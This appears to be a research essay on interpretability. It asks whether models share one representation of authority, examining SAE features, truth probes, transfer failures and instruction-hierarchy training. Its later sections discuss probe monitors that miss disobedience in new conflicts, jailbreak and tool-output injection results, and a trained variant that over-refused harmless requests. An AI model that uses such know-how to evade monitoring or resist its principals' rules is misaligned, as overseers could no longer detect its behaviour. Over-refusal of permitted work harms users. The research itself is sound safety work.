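- **One merged feature**, which points along *c* + *s*<sub>1</sub>. That sum has length √2, so the feature needs an activation of √2. The penalty is about 1.41, times λ.

The reconstructions are equally good, so training favours the merged feature. In a legal context, where the activation is *c* + *s*<sub>2</sub>, it favours a second merged feature for the same reason. The cosine between the two is

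(*c* + *s*<sub>1</sub>) · (*c* + *s*<sub>2</sub>) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The dictionary now has a feature for medical authority and one for legal authority, but none for authority in general. What the two features share is visible only in the angle between them. By the earlier rule, the cosine of that angle implies a shared part of length 0.71, which matches the length of *c*'s contribution to each merged feature. Averaging ten such features would give a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to *c*.

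Some SAEs favour merging even more strongly. The objective of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). Merging two features into one therefore reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.

A weaker shared part is harder to detect. If *c* is only 0.3 times as long as the context direction, merging still lowers the original penalty from 1.30 to 1.04, but the cosine between the merged features is 0.09/1.09 ≈ 0.08, which unrelated directions can also have.

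Merging works best when authority and context always occur in the same proportion. If medical claims ranged from gossip to textbook statements, the length of *c* would vary while *s*<sub>1</sub> stayed the same, and one merged feature could reconstruct only one level of authority exactly. A separate authority feature might then be worth the extra sparsity penalty.

A sparse autoencoder can therefore learn a list of narrow features under any of the three candidate answers. If the model has separate representations, there is no *c* to find, and if it has one representation or a shared core, training may merge *c* into the features for each context. The authority features that Yu and colleagues found, such as those for organisational charts and food-safety rules, are compatible with all three answers.

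### Splitting and absorption

The same example shows why the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose each of ten contexts occurs both with authority (*c* + *s*<sub>k</sub>) and without it (*s*<sub>k</sub> alone). The SAE needs ten features for the contexts, and it uses any remaining entries to represent authority in the way that minimizes the penalty.

| Dictionary size | Features active only with authority | What happens to the general authority feature |
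|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | It is active in all ten contexts |
| 12 | 2 | It is active in nine contexts and silent in the tenth |
| 20 | 10 | It is gone, and each context has a merged feature |

The model's activations are the same in every row, but an experimenter would conclude that authority is one feature when using the smallest dictionary and ten when using the largest.

The last row shows **feature splitting**, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. The middle row shows **feature absorption**. If the twelfth entry is a merged feature for medical authority, it alone can reconstruct a physician's hint with a penalty of 1.41, whereas using the general feature and the medical context feature together would give a penalty of 2. The general feature therefore does not fire on physicians, even though *c* is present in the activation. It would look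 like a concept of authority that covers managers and judges but not doctors, and that gap would come from the SAE rather than the model.

Makelov's team observed that SAEs tend to "over-split" what is intuitively one concept, and reproduced this in toy models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) adds, in a review of earlier work, that absorption can make a feature fail on part of the concept it seems to represent. It also reports that researchers have found no set of basic features that stays the same at every dictionary size.

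Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Some features were "dead", meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding these leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million features, so the number in use still rose twelvefold from the smallest SAE to the largest. The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A small authority component could be in that remainder and have no feature.

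To detect absorption, an experimenter must measure a feature's *sensitivity*, which is how reliably it responds to all the text that fits its description. Templeton's team instead measured *specificity*, which is how reliably the description fits the text that activates the feature. They found it was high for strong activations of four features, but had more difficulty measuring sensitivity. Sensitivity matters more for authority because a feature that responds only to judges is perfectly specific to authority, but can't show whether the model represents judges and physicians in the same way.

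### A shared core in refusals

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to compare 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions that lack necessary information, and tasks the model can't do. Directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Noise can't explain these differences, because directions fitted on different samples from the same category had cosine similarities of about 0.96–0.99.

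The team then used SAEs with 16,384 features per layer to look for the features behind these directions in Gemma-2-9B. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. At the three layers they examined, 878, 893 and 882 features were on all 11 lists. Two random lists would share about 61 features, and 11 random lists would share none. Roughly 300 other features appeared on some lists but not all. Joad and colleagues describe this as a reusable core plus a longer tail of features for particular styles or subjects.

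This result matches the third candidate answer, but for refusal rather than authority. The size of the core is uncertain for two reasons. First, the harmless prompts for ten of the eleven categories came from the same pool, so any feature that was rare in that pool would rank higher on all ten lists. Using the same comparison set can also raise cosines, as it did for Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts. But the eleventh category seems to have had its own harmless prompts and still shared the core, so the pool is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

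Second, 1,000 features is a lot for the one token position the team examined, just before the model's answer. If fewer than 1,000 features were more common on refused prompts at that position, features that showed no difference would fill the rest of each list. Any fixed rule for breaking ties would then put many of the same features on all 11 lists. Counting the features that were more common on refused prompts would show whether this happened.

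Directions can share most of their features without being almost the same. About 88% of the features in each list were common to all categories, while cosines of 0.4–0.6 imply a shared part with 63–77% of each direction's length. The two figures can differ because a count gives every feature equal weight, however strongly it is active.

A similar study of authority could rank the features involved in favoring experts over passers-by, system messages over users, and managers over customers, using separate comparison prompts for each task. A large overlap among the top features would be evidence of a shared core, but a small overlap would be harder to interpret, because feature splitting could leave each task with its own merged features even if *c* were common to all three. The experimenter would also have to check whether those features point in similar directions.

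### Two labels for one feature

Language models write most of the labels for SAE features, and these labels can be imprecise. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, gives two automatic labels for feature 3903 in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as "phrases related to authority or responsibility", and GPT-4o mini described it as "phrases indicating a sense of duty or obligation".

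Those are different concepts, because the warehouse manager has authority and the clerk has the duty. A researcher searching for authority features would find feature 3903 under the first label but miss it under the second, so the number of authority features would depend on which model wrote the labels.

The feature's direction most increases the scores of "Vladimir", "Zot", "actual" and "assorted", which fit neither label. This is only weak evidence against the labels, because later layers can use the direction in ways that this calculation doesn't capture. Neuronpedia labels a feature from another GPT-2 Small dictionary "phrases related to authority and permission", and that feature most promotes "authorization". But it also promotes "designation", "moniker" and the beginning of "auspices". All of these can follow "under the", so the feature may have more to do with that phrase than with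 permission.

Test sentences could show whether feature 3903 represents obligation or authority. "The clerk promised to stay" describes a duty that nobody in authority imposed. "The governor can pardon the prisoner" describes a power without mentioning a duty. A feature for obligation should respond to the first sentence, and a feature for authority to the second.

A feature's label can also depend on the texts used to write it. Joad's team labelled the same refusal features several times, using different sets of prompts. Given the combined set, GPT-4 described one feature as requests with missing input or external content. Given prompts about crime, it described the same feature as requests for malware and for exposing people's private information, and given prompts about unsupported tasks, as requests to translate or transcribe attached media. A researcher who saw only one of these labels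 might have mistaken a shared feature for a specialised one.

### When a feature is active and what it does

Even an accurate label may describe only the texts that activate a feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether such labels also predict how a feature affects what the model writes. Researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength. The steering-grids study varied the strength and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions.

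The clearest result concerns a Gemma-2-2B feature labeled as relating to AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. The team asked the model introspective questions, such as which question fascinates it. Without steering, 35 of 36 responses contained an "as an AI" disclaimer, and two used a collective "we" voice. When the team pushed activations against the feature's direction at a moderate strength, disclaimers fell to 22 of 36 responses, and all 36 used the "we" voice. One would expect fewer disclaimers from the feature's label, but not the change in voice. The text was about as varied as before, and 89% of responses passed a check for repetition.

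A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less convincing result. Steering replaced many disclaimers with contemplative language, but only 12 of 96 responses passed the repetition check. The team then screened 50 Qwen features, including this one, and found no other coherent change of this kind. They attribute this to the model's text breaking down at the steering strengths where its style changes, so the screen can't show how common such changes are. The study's best evidence that a label can miss a feature's effect therefore comes from one feature tested on three prompts.

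The same problem could easily arise with authority. Strengthening a feature that is active on court orders and company rules might make a model sound formal without making it more likely to follow a system message. Testing whether the feature deserves the label "authority" would require setting it to several strengths and using prompts in which the model can obey the system message without sounding formal.

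Results for groups of features give reason to guard against the opposite error. Three Qwen features concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and car repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together produced text with meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 responses. The codes appeared in none of 360 responses when other groups of three were suppressed, and in only 6 of 2,400 responses with random directions that distorted the activations about as much.

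Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that when one feature is suppressed, the others compensate. If authority is split across several features, removing one might likewise have little effect, even if the model relies on the group. So a null result for one feature wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the concept of authority.

### Are SAE features useful for steering?

The evidence on steering is mixed. Wu and colleagues introduced the AxBench benchmark in 2025 and found that simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. In AxBench, a model follows ordinary instructions while an experimenter tries to make it mention a concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o rates each response for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

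Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this result underestimates SAEs because the features were poorly labeled. They matched features from Gemma Scope to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only features that also seemed likely to affect the output. SAE steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights, but still worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. They also chose the best steering strength for each feature separately, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all features, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

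SAE features worked well when people used labelled data to select them. This helps anyone who wants to test authority features, but it weakens the case for SAEs as a neutral method, because the labels bring back the experimenter's own categories. AxBench measures whether a concept appears in the text, so its results bear on authority as a topic but not as a status someone holds.

### The case for individual neurons

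If SAE features depend so much on how researchers train them, the model's own neurons, the individual units in each layer's MLP, may be better to count. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But in early 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features are.

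Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. It is similarly hard to decide what counts as one feature for authority.

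The number of authority features may also depend on size if we count neurons instead of SAE features. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had neurons for specific cars. Likewise, a small language model might have a single neuron for people in charge, while a large one has separate neurons for judges, managers and physicians. That would be a difference between the models themselves, whereas two SAEs of different sizes can give different numbers of authority features for the same model.

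A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested automatic descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The test was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text. The descriptions "authority" and "duty" might both pass for the same neuron, because random text rarely concerns either. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

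One study kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the model it tested, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same limit on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. These results don't directly show what the neurons mean, but they suggest that a study of authority in a large model would have to examine many neurons at once.

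What a neuron adds to the residual stream can reveal a connection between seemingly unrelated texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

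The example also shows that a neuron can be active for two things without representing a concept they share. The program and the Gospel share little besides a name. Similarly, a neuron that is active for both a physician's hint and a developer's rule might make the word "therefore" or a formal style more likely, without representing authority.

Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. An experimenter could therefore look for neurons that are active for both the physician and the developer, switch them off, and check whether the model both defers less to the physician and follows the developer's rule less often. Switching them off in groups would be safer, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many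 neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong.

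## Why does a direction learned on one task often fail on another?

In Qwen2.5-7B, the authority directions that Shih and colleagues fitted on colours had little effect on claims about materials. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng's probe for system–user conflicts had almost nothing in common with the probes for CEOs and scientific journals. One explanation is that the models don't use a shared concept of authority across these tasks, but there are at least four others. For each explanation, the table gives a result that would favour it over the rest.

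| Explanation | Result that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The tasks share no concept | Nothing fitted on one task helps on the other, whatever the probe, layer or position, even when the fits are precise |
| They share a quantity but write it along different directions | Borrowed directions fail, but each grade of credibility in one task has the matching effect in the other after one fixed conversion |
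| The shared representation is nonlinear | A nonlinear probe works on the second task without retraining, while linear probes fail |
| The fitted direction is noisy or includes the prompt's format | More prompts, or more varied ones, restore transfer to a task left out of the fitting |
| The experimenter used the wrong layer or token | The same procedure succeeds at another layer or token |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Binding by multiplication, for example, would make the shared representation nonlinear and also give each task its own direction. The hardest explanation to establish is that the model has no shared concept at all, because another layer or a more flexible probe might still reveal one.

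Nobody has run all of these tests on authority. Researchers have got further with word relations, such as "opposite of", and with truth.

### Two kinds of vector for "opposite of"

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether models represent a relation the same way regardless of prompt format. They presented seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, causes and plurals, in three formats: English examples (hot → cold), examples in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, and tested four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

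They selected attention heads in two ways:

- To find heads that drive the answer, they scrambled a prompt's examples, so that "house" led to "cold", and then restored one head's normal output at a time. The heads that did most to bring back the right answer supply the *function vector*, which is the sum of their outputs.
- To find heads that represent the relation in any format, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. The heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation supply the *concept vector*.

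Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors grouped by question type, with an average cosine of 0.90 within a type. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though question type still had some effect (0.55 within a type). The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors didn't overlap in any of the models. There was some overlap further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists would share about 10.

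The team then steered models on prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English–French translation. In one prompt, Llama-3.1-70B tended to translate "salty" into French. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when the team added a vector for "opposite of".

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
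| French examples | The beginnings of two French words for "sweet" (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Across relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but concept vectors kept more of their effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors did almost nothing on prompts that contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs from each format into scrambled prompts in each of the others. The five most influential heads always included some from the function vector but none from the concept vector. They conclude that a model can hold an abstract concept that is largely distinct from what drives its behaviour. They leave open whether the concept heads pass information to the function heads or only act as a backup.

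The copying test might understate the role of the concept heads because it changed one head at a time. If several heads do the same job, restoring one of them would have little effect. The steering may overstate their role, since it worked best at 10 to 15 times the heads' average output.

The near-orthogonality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the cosines compare whole vectors. Suppose a function vector of length 1 is the sum of a format part and a perpendicular relation part. If two relations in the same format have a cosine of 0.90, the format part makes up 90% of the squared length. The same relation in two formats would then have a cosine of at most 0.10, even if the relation part were identical in both. Subtracting each format's average vector first would show whether the relation itself changes direction. The copying results suggest that something carries over between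 formats. Copying outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, although copying in the other direction raised it by only 0.02.

Authority could work similarly. A model might have a stable representation of who outranks whom, while the attention heads that resolve a conflict between a system message and a user depend on the layout of the chat. Directions fitted to the model's choices would then fail to transfer even though a shared concept exists.

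### Is there a general direction for truth?

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported finding directions that separate true statements from false ones and also work on new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* compares some of their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. The wording classifier scored 49%, so shared vocabulary can't explain the transfer.

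Probes fitted on "larger than" statements alone did far worse on "smaller than" statements, with an accuracy of 7% in the 13B model, much worse than guessing, and 55% in the 70B model. The 13B model's probe had probably learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which holds for true "larger than" statements but for false "smaller than" ones. Fitting on both kinds of statement removed that clue and fixed the failure, which here came from the format of the training statements.

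Azizian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, arguing that models have several incompatible "geometries of truth". But their probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, and two of these probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The probes for biology and mathematics were isolated from the others.

To support their conclusion, they trained sparse probes, which use only some of the numbers in an activation. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes had less than 15% of their numbers in common. But when several numbers rise and fall together, a sparse probe tends to keep only one, and two probes can easily keep different ones. They also found that no weighted sum of the probes for six tasks matched the seventh task's own probe. This rules out a single direction for all seven tasks, but they could still share a core, since a sum of the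 other tasks' probes would lack the part specific to the seventh.

The two studies also used different labels. Marks and Tegmark labelled statements as true or false, whereas Azizian's team recorded whether the model's own answer was right. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, show how much this can matter. In 12 models, they subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. On three knowledge benchmarks, the directions were similar to one another and seemed to reflect which answer the model had chosen. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the direction was nearly orthogonal to the others and seemed to depend mostly on whether the answer's text was true.

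"Correct" therefore covered two different quantities, and there was no reason to expect a probe for one to work on the other. The same could happen with a label such as "followed the higher-ranked source", which might cover both obeying an instruction and believing a claim.

Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions coexist, which would explain why both sides found evidence. They fitted a probe on all their kinds of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, then repeated the process. The first direction classified every kind with 85–100% accuracy. After they removed every direction that several kinds shared, new probes still worked on the kind they were fitted on but scored close to chance on the others. A probe fitted on a single kind of truth can therefore mix general and specific directions, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture.

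Training also changes the mixture. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes for factual truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying, in which a model adopts the answer of a user who claims scientific expertise. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59. If the same is true of authority, a base model could have a larger shared core than the chat model trained from it. Shih's team tested only instruction-tuned models, so we can't tell from their results.

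### Layers, tasks and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some of their statements are about which country a city is in, with or without "not", or join two such claims. Others require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. The rest are sums with one to three operations.

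In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On statements with "not", its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave like this. In the middle layers, probes fitted the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

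The team measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along two directions, one that reverses when "not" is added to a statement and one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation and the stable one for 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the stable direction accounted for more after that. An experimenter who looked only at layer 7 would wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of truth.

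Even at a good layer, some probes didn't transfer well. At layer 25, a probe fitted on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the statements about cities without counting, a much bigger change of subject than colours to materials. But a probe fitted on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on counting over five, where a probe fitted on that task reached 0.82. Statements that look alike can still require different work, since with two cities a model can check each one separately without keeping a count.

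Adding an instruction also changed the directions. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the probes became almost orthogonal to those fitted on the statement alone. Probes fitted under differently worded instructions were very similar to one another. One possible reason is that the question makes the model prepare a yes-or-no answer. Instructions also improved transfer in some cases. For probes fitted on one-step sums and tested on city facts, the score rose from 0.96 to 1.00.

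How well a direction transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted correctness probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the others. In Llama, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label. In Gemma, the probes had the largest advantage within a dataset, but on other datasets they did worse on average than always guessing the more common label.

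### Refitting, nonlinear probes and mismatched positions

Fitting a new probe on each of two tasks isn't enough to show that a model represents the *same* quantity along different directions in them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe fitted on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18–0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers. A probe refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99, and the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08. The paper calls the failure "one of orientation, not of absence". But a refitted probe finds whatever separates the two classes, which may be truth in one dataset and writing style in the other. The number experiments by Juan's team are better evidence of a shared quantity, because an exact value had to carry over from text to images.

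A nonlinear probe can detect a shared representation that linear probes miss, but the results so far are mixed. Azizian's team trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks on six tasks, and it did no better than a linear probe on the seventh. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports a success in Gemma-2-2B, where a small neural network fitted at a token added for evaluation also worked at the end of the text without that token, and did much better there than any linear probe. The same transfer was near chance in Llama-3.2-3B and not significant in Qwen2.5-3B. A success like Gemma's is more informative than a failure, because a flexible probe can fit its training task in many ways that don't apply to other tasks.

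A signal that probes detect can look useless because of where researchers intervene in the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to spot medical emergencies in 400 patient messages. The model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, although probes separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering corrected 24% of the missed hazards but undid 6% of the correct detections. They infer that the model has knowledge that current methods can't turn into action.

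But the probes averaged activations over the whole message, while the steering changed only the last token. The source of a message also correlated with hazard, since physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages and real patients wrote 188 of the 256 harmless ones. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83, so the probes' results may partly reflect the format of the messages rather than the model's knowledge of the hazard.

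### Does the architecture require a fixed direction?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer has to represent certain features along the same direction, or at least in the same subspace, in every context. Some parts of a transformer read the residual stream linearly, using matrices that don't change from prompt to prompt. An attention head multiplies the stream by one such matrix to determine what to copy, and the output layer multiplies it by another to score possible next tokens.

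Suppose such a part, with matrix *W*, gives access to a feature *f* in every context *c*. Then some fixed set of weights φ recovers a function *g* of the feature's value from the activation *h*(*c*):

φᵀ*W h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*))

If we write *w* for *W*ᵀφ, this becomes *w · h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*)). If two contexts have the same value of *f*, their vectors *h*(*c*) therefore lie at the same point along *w* and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. The direction *w* depends on the feature and the matrix, not on the context.

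The proof assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every position, and that the copying and output steps are linear. Standard transformers meet these conditions. The proof also defines the features it covers as those that one fixed set of weights can read in *all* contexts. This assumption is more demanding, and it is nearly the same as the conclusion. Transfer tests are meant to check whether authority is such a feature.

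The supporting experiments mostly vary wording within one task. In 91.5% of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, for instance, the activation for a country's name was more similar to activations for descriptions of that country ("the country of the Eiffel Tower") than to activations for descriptions of other countries. This is evidence for a component that persists across paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same component for different tasks.

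Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that features may behave differently if they work through nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that determines which tokens a head draws on. This could matter for authority, since a model might follow a system message over other instructions simply because more heads draw on it.

Failed transfer doesn't contradict the theorem. If one head reads authority in the colour task and another reads it in the materials task, each can have its own fixed direction. Even if both tasks share one readout, their differences of means can be nearly orthogonal. Suppose high authority changes activations by (1, 3, 0) in the colour task and by (1, 0, 3) in the materials task, and the readout uses only the first number. The cosine between the two differences is 0.1, but the readout changes by 1 in both tasks.

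Interchange and steering would then give very different results. Swapping values between material prompts along the colour direction would move the readout by 0.1, or 10% of its natural change. Adding the whole colour difference would move it by 1, as much as authority does naturally. The earlier arithmetic gave a weak effect for both because it was based on the assumption that the model responds to a task's whole direction. Shih's team used interchange between colours and materials. Steering material prompts with the colour difference at its natural size would show whether a shared readout explains their weak result.

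### Which explanations fit the authority results?

Shih's team got nearly the same colour direction from different halves of the data, so random noise is an unlikely explanation for the failure with colours and materials. The material directions worked well at the same layers, so the choice of layers can't be the whole problem either. The material directions also had a clear effect on colours, which suggests that the two tasks share something, though it might be a general tendency to copy from the prompt.

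The other explanations have not been ruled out. Values from colour prompts worked along the material directions, which a shared quantity with different directions would predict, but simple averages worked too. No one has tried a nonlinear probe on these tasks. The fitted directions may include features of the prompts unrelated to authority, as in the example with three numbers. The effect of token position is also untested, because all the directions come from the last token of the prompt. Qwen might represent "unverified" the same way for every subject at the words of the claim, then convert it into a push towards a particular kind of answer by the last token.

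For states and countries, the borrowed directions worked as probes and failed only in the swaps, which suggests a different problem. Changing one layer at a time may have been too small an intervention, or the signal the probes read may not be what drives the answer, as with the concept vectors of Opiełka's team.

All five explanations remain possible for system messages and social cues. Zeng's near-zero cosines could come from prompt layout, a noisy probe or the fitting method, even if Llama-3.1-8B represents authority the same way in both cases.

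## What does each answer imply for generalisation?

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on conflicts in which the system message sets a format and the user asks for a different one. Later, a system message forbids the chatbot to reveal a customer's address, and a user asks for it. If the model handles both kinds of conflict with one representation of authority, the training should help with the second. If it uses a separate representation for each, there is no particular reason to expect the training to help.

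### Predictions for training, monitoring and steering

We can use the earlier worked examples to put numbers on each candidate answer. As before, we assume the shared core has a length of 0.51, so the directions for two kinds of conflict have a cosine of 0.26.

Treat training as a push of fixed size along whatever direction the training conflicts use. The share of the effect that reaches a new kind of conflict is then the cosine between the two directions, which is 26% for the shared core. If the developer trains on *k* kinds of conflict at once, the share becomes

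*c*²√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*²)

This gives 39% for four kinds and 48% for 24, with a maximum of 51%, the length of the core. Variety in training should therefore help if the conflicts share a core, but make no difference if they share everything or nothing.

Suppose a developer monitors a model with a probe, fitted on formatting conflicts, that detects when the model is about to side with the user. Disobedient replies score 10 noise units above obedient ones, so the developer sets an alarm halfway, at 5. With a shared core, the gap in the address conflict is only 2.6 units. The AUROC is still 0.97, but the alarm catches just 0.8% of disobedient replies. If the developer lowers the threshold until 1% of obedient replies set off the alarm, it catches 61% of disobedient ones. Finding that threshold requires ordinary replies from the new setting, but no disobedient ones.

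Suppose steering a model along its direction for role rank raises the rate at which it follows its system message from 50% to 88%, which adds 2 to the log-odds. Suppose also that, without steering, the model adopts a physician's wrong hint 20% of the time. If one representation serves both kinds of authority, the same steering would also add 2 to the log-odds of adopting the hint, raising that rate to 65%.

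| | One representation | Separate representations | Shared core of length 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training effect that carries over from one kind of conflict | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| The same, from 24 kinds | 100% | 0% | 48% |
| Disobedience caught at the original threshold | almost all | almost none | 0.8% |
| Disobedience caught at 1% false alarms | almost all | 1% | 61% |
| Physician's wrong hint adopted after steering | 65% | 20% | 30% |

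Real training is much less targeted than a push because it can change any weight in the model. It might teach the model a habit that works in both conflicts without relying on a representation of authority, such as refusing anything that looks like an attempt to override a rule. It might also strengthen only the link between authority and formatting, and then nothing would carry over even if the representation were shared.

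### From formatting rules to safety rules

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. The trained models also resisted kinds of attack not included in the training. Zeng and colleagues, reviewing the work that followed, conclude that it is hard to get models to follow the hierarchy robustly without such training.

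*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the address example. The researchers used reinforcement learning on 7,192 prompts whose system messages set rules about format, quantity or keywords, such as writing only in lowercase. In half of the prompts, the user's message contradicted the rule. None of the prompts concerned safety. The researchers then put safety rules in the system message and tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break such rules. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including two versions that skipped part of the training.

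| | Score on instruction conflicts | Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.5% | 64.1% | 99.2% |
| Trained without conflicting prompts | 54.0% | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Trained with conflicting prompts | 63.5% | 41.3% | 97.6% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 45.3% | 27.6% | 77.6% |

Practice at following compatible instructions accounts for only about 6 of the 23 points by which jailbreaks fell, so most of the gain depends on training with conflicting instructions. The last row shows that a good safety score can be misleading. That version resisted the most jailbreaks, but it seems to have learned to refuse, since it also turned away more than a fifth of harmless requests and did slightly worse than the untrained model on ordinary conflicts.

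The successful version could transfer because of what it writes before answering. Its prompt included the rule that the system message takes precedence, and after training, it discussed how the two messages related in 92% of its reasoning on conflicts, up from 68%. A model that has written "the system prompt wins" can apply that rule to conflicts over lowercase letters and over bomb recipes, even if it represented the two conflicts quite differently before writing it.

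Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact rule for what a model should do. It starts with *B*<sub>0</sub>, the set of all possible replies, and goes down the ranks from system to developer to user to tool. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if that leaves any replies, and *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

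A model that simply ignored users would break this rule, because a user's instruction still counts whenever it is compatible with those above it.

Researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can check, such as including the word "kiwi", producing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret, while a second model kept writing new lower-ranked messages to make it fail. After training, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained safety rules. On an internal test of instructions hidden in tool outputs, the pass rate rose from 44% to 100%. But the model didn't improve on one kind of conflict.

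| Who should win | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System over user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer over user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System over developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

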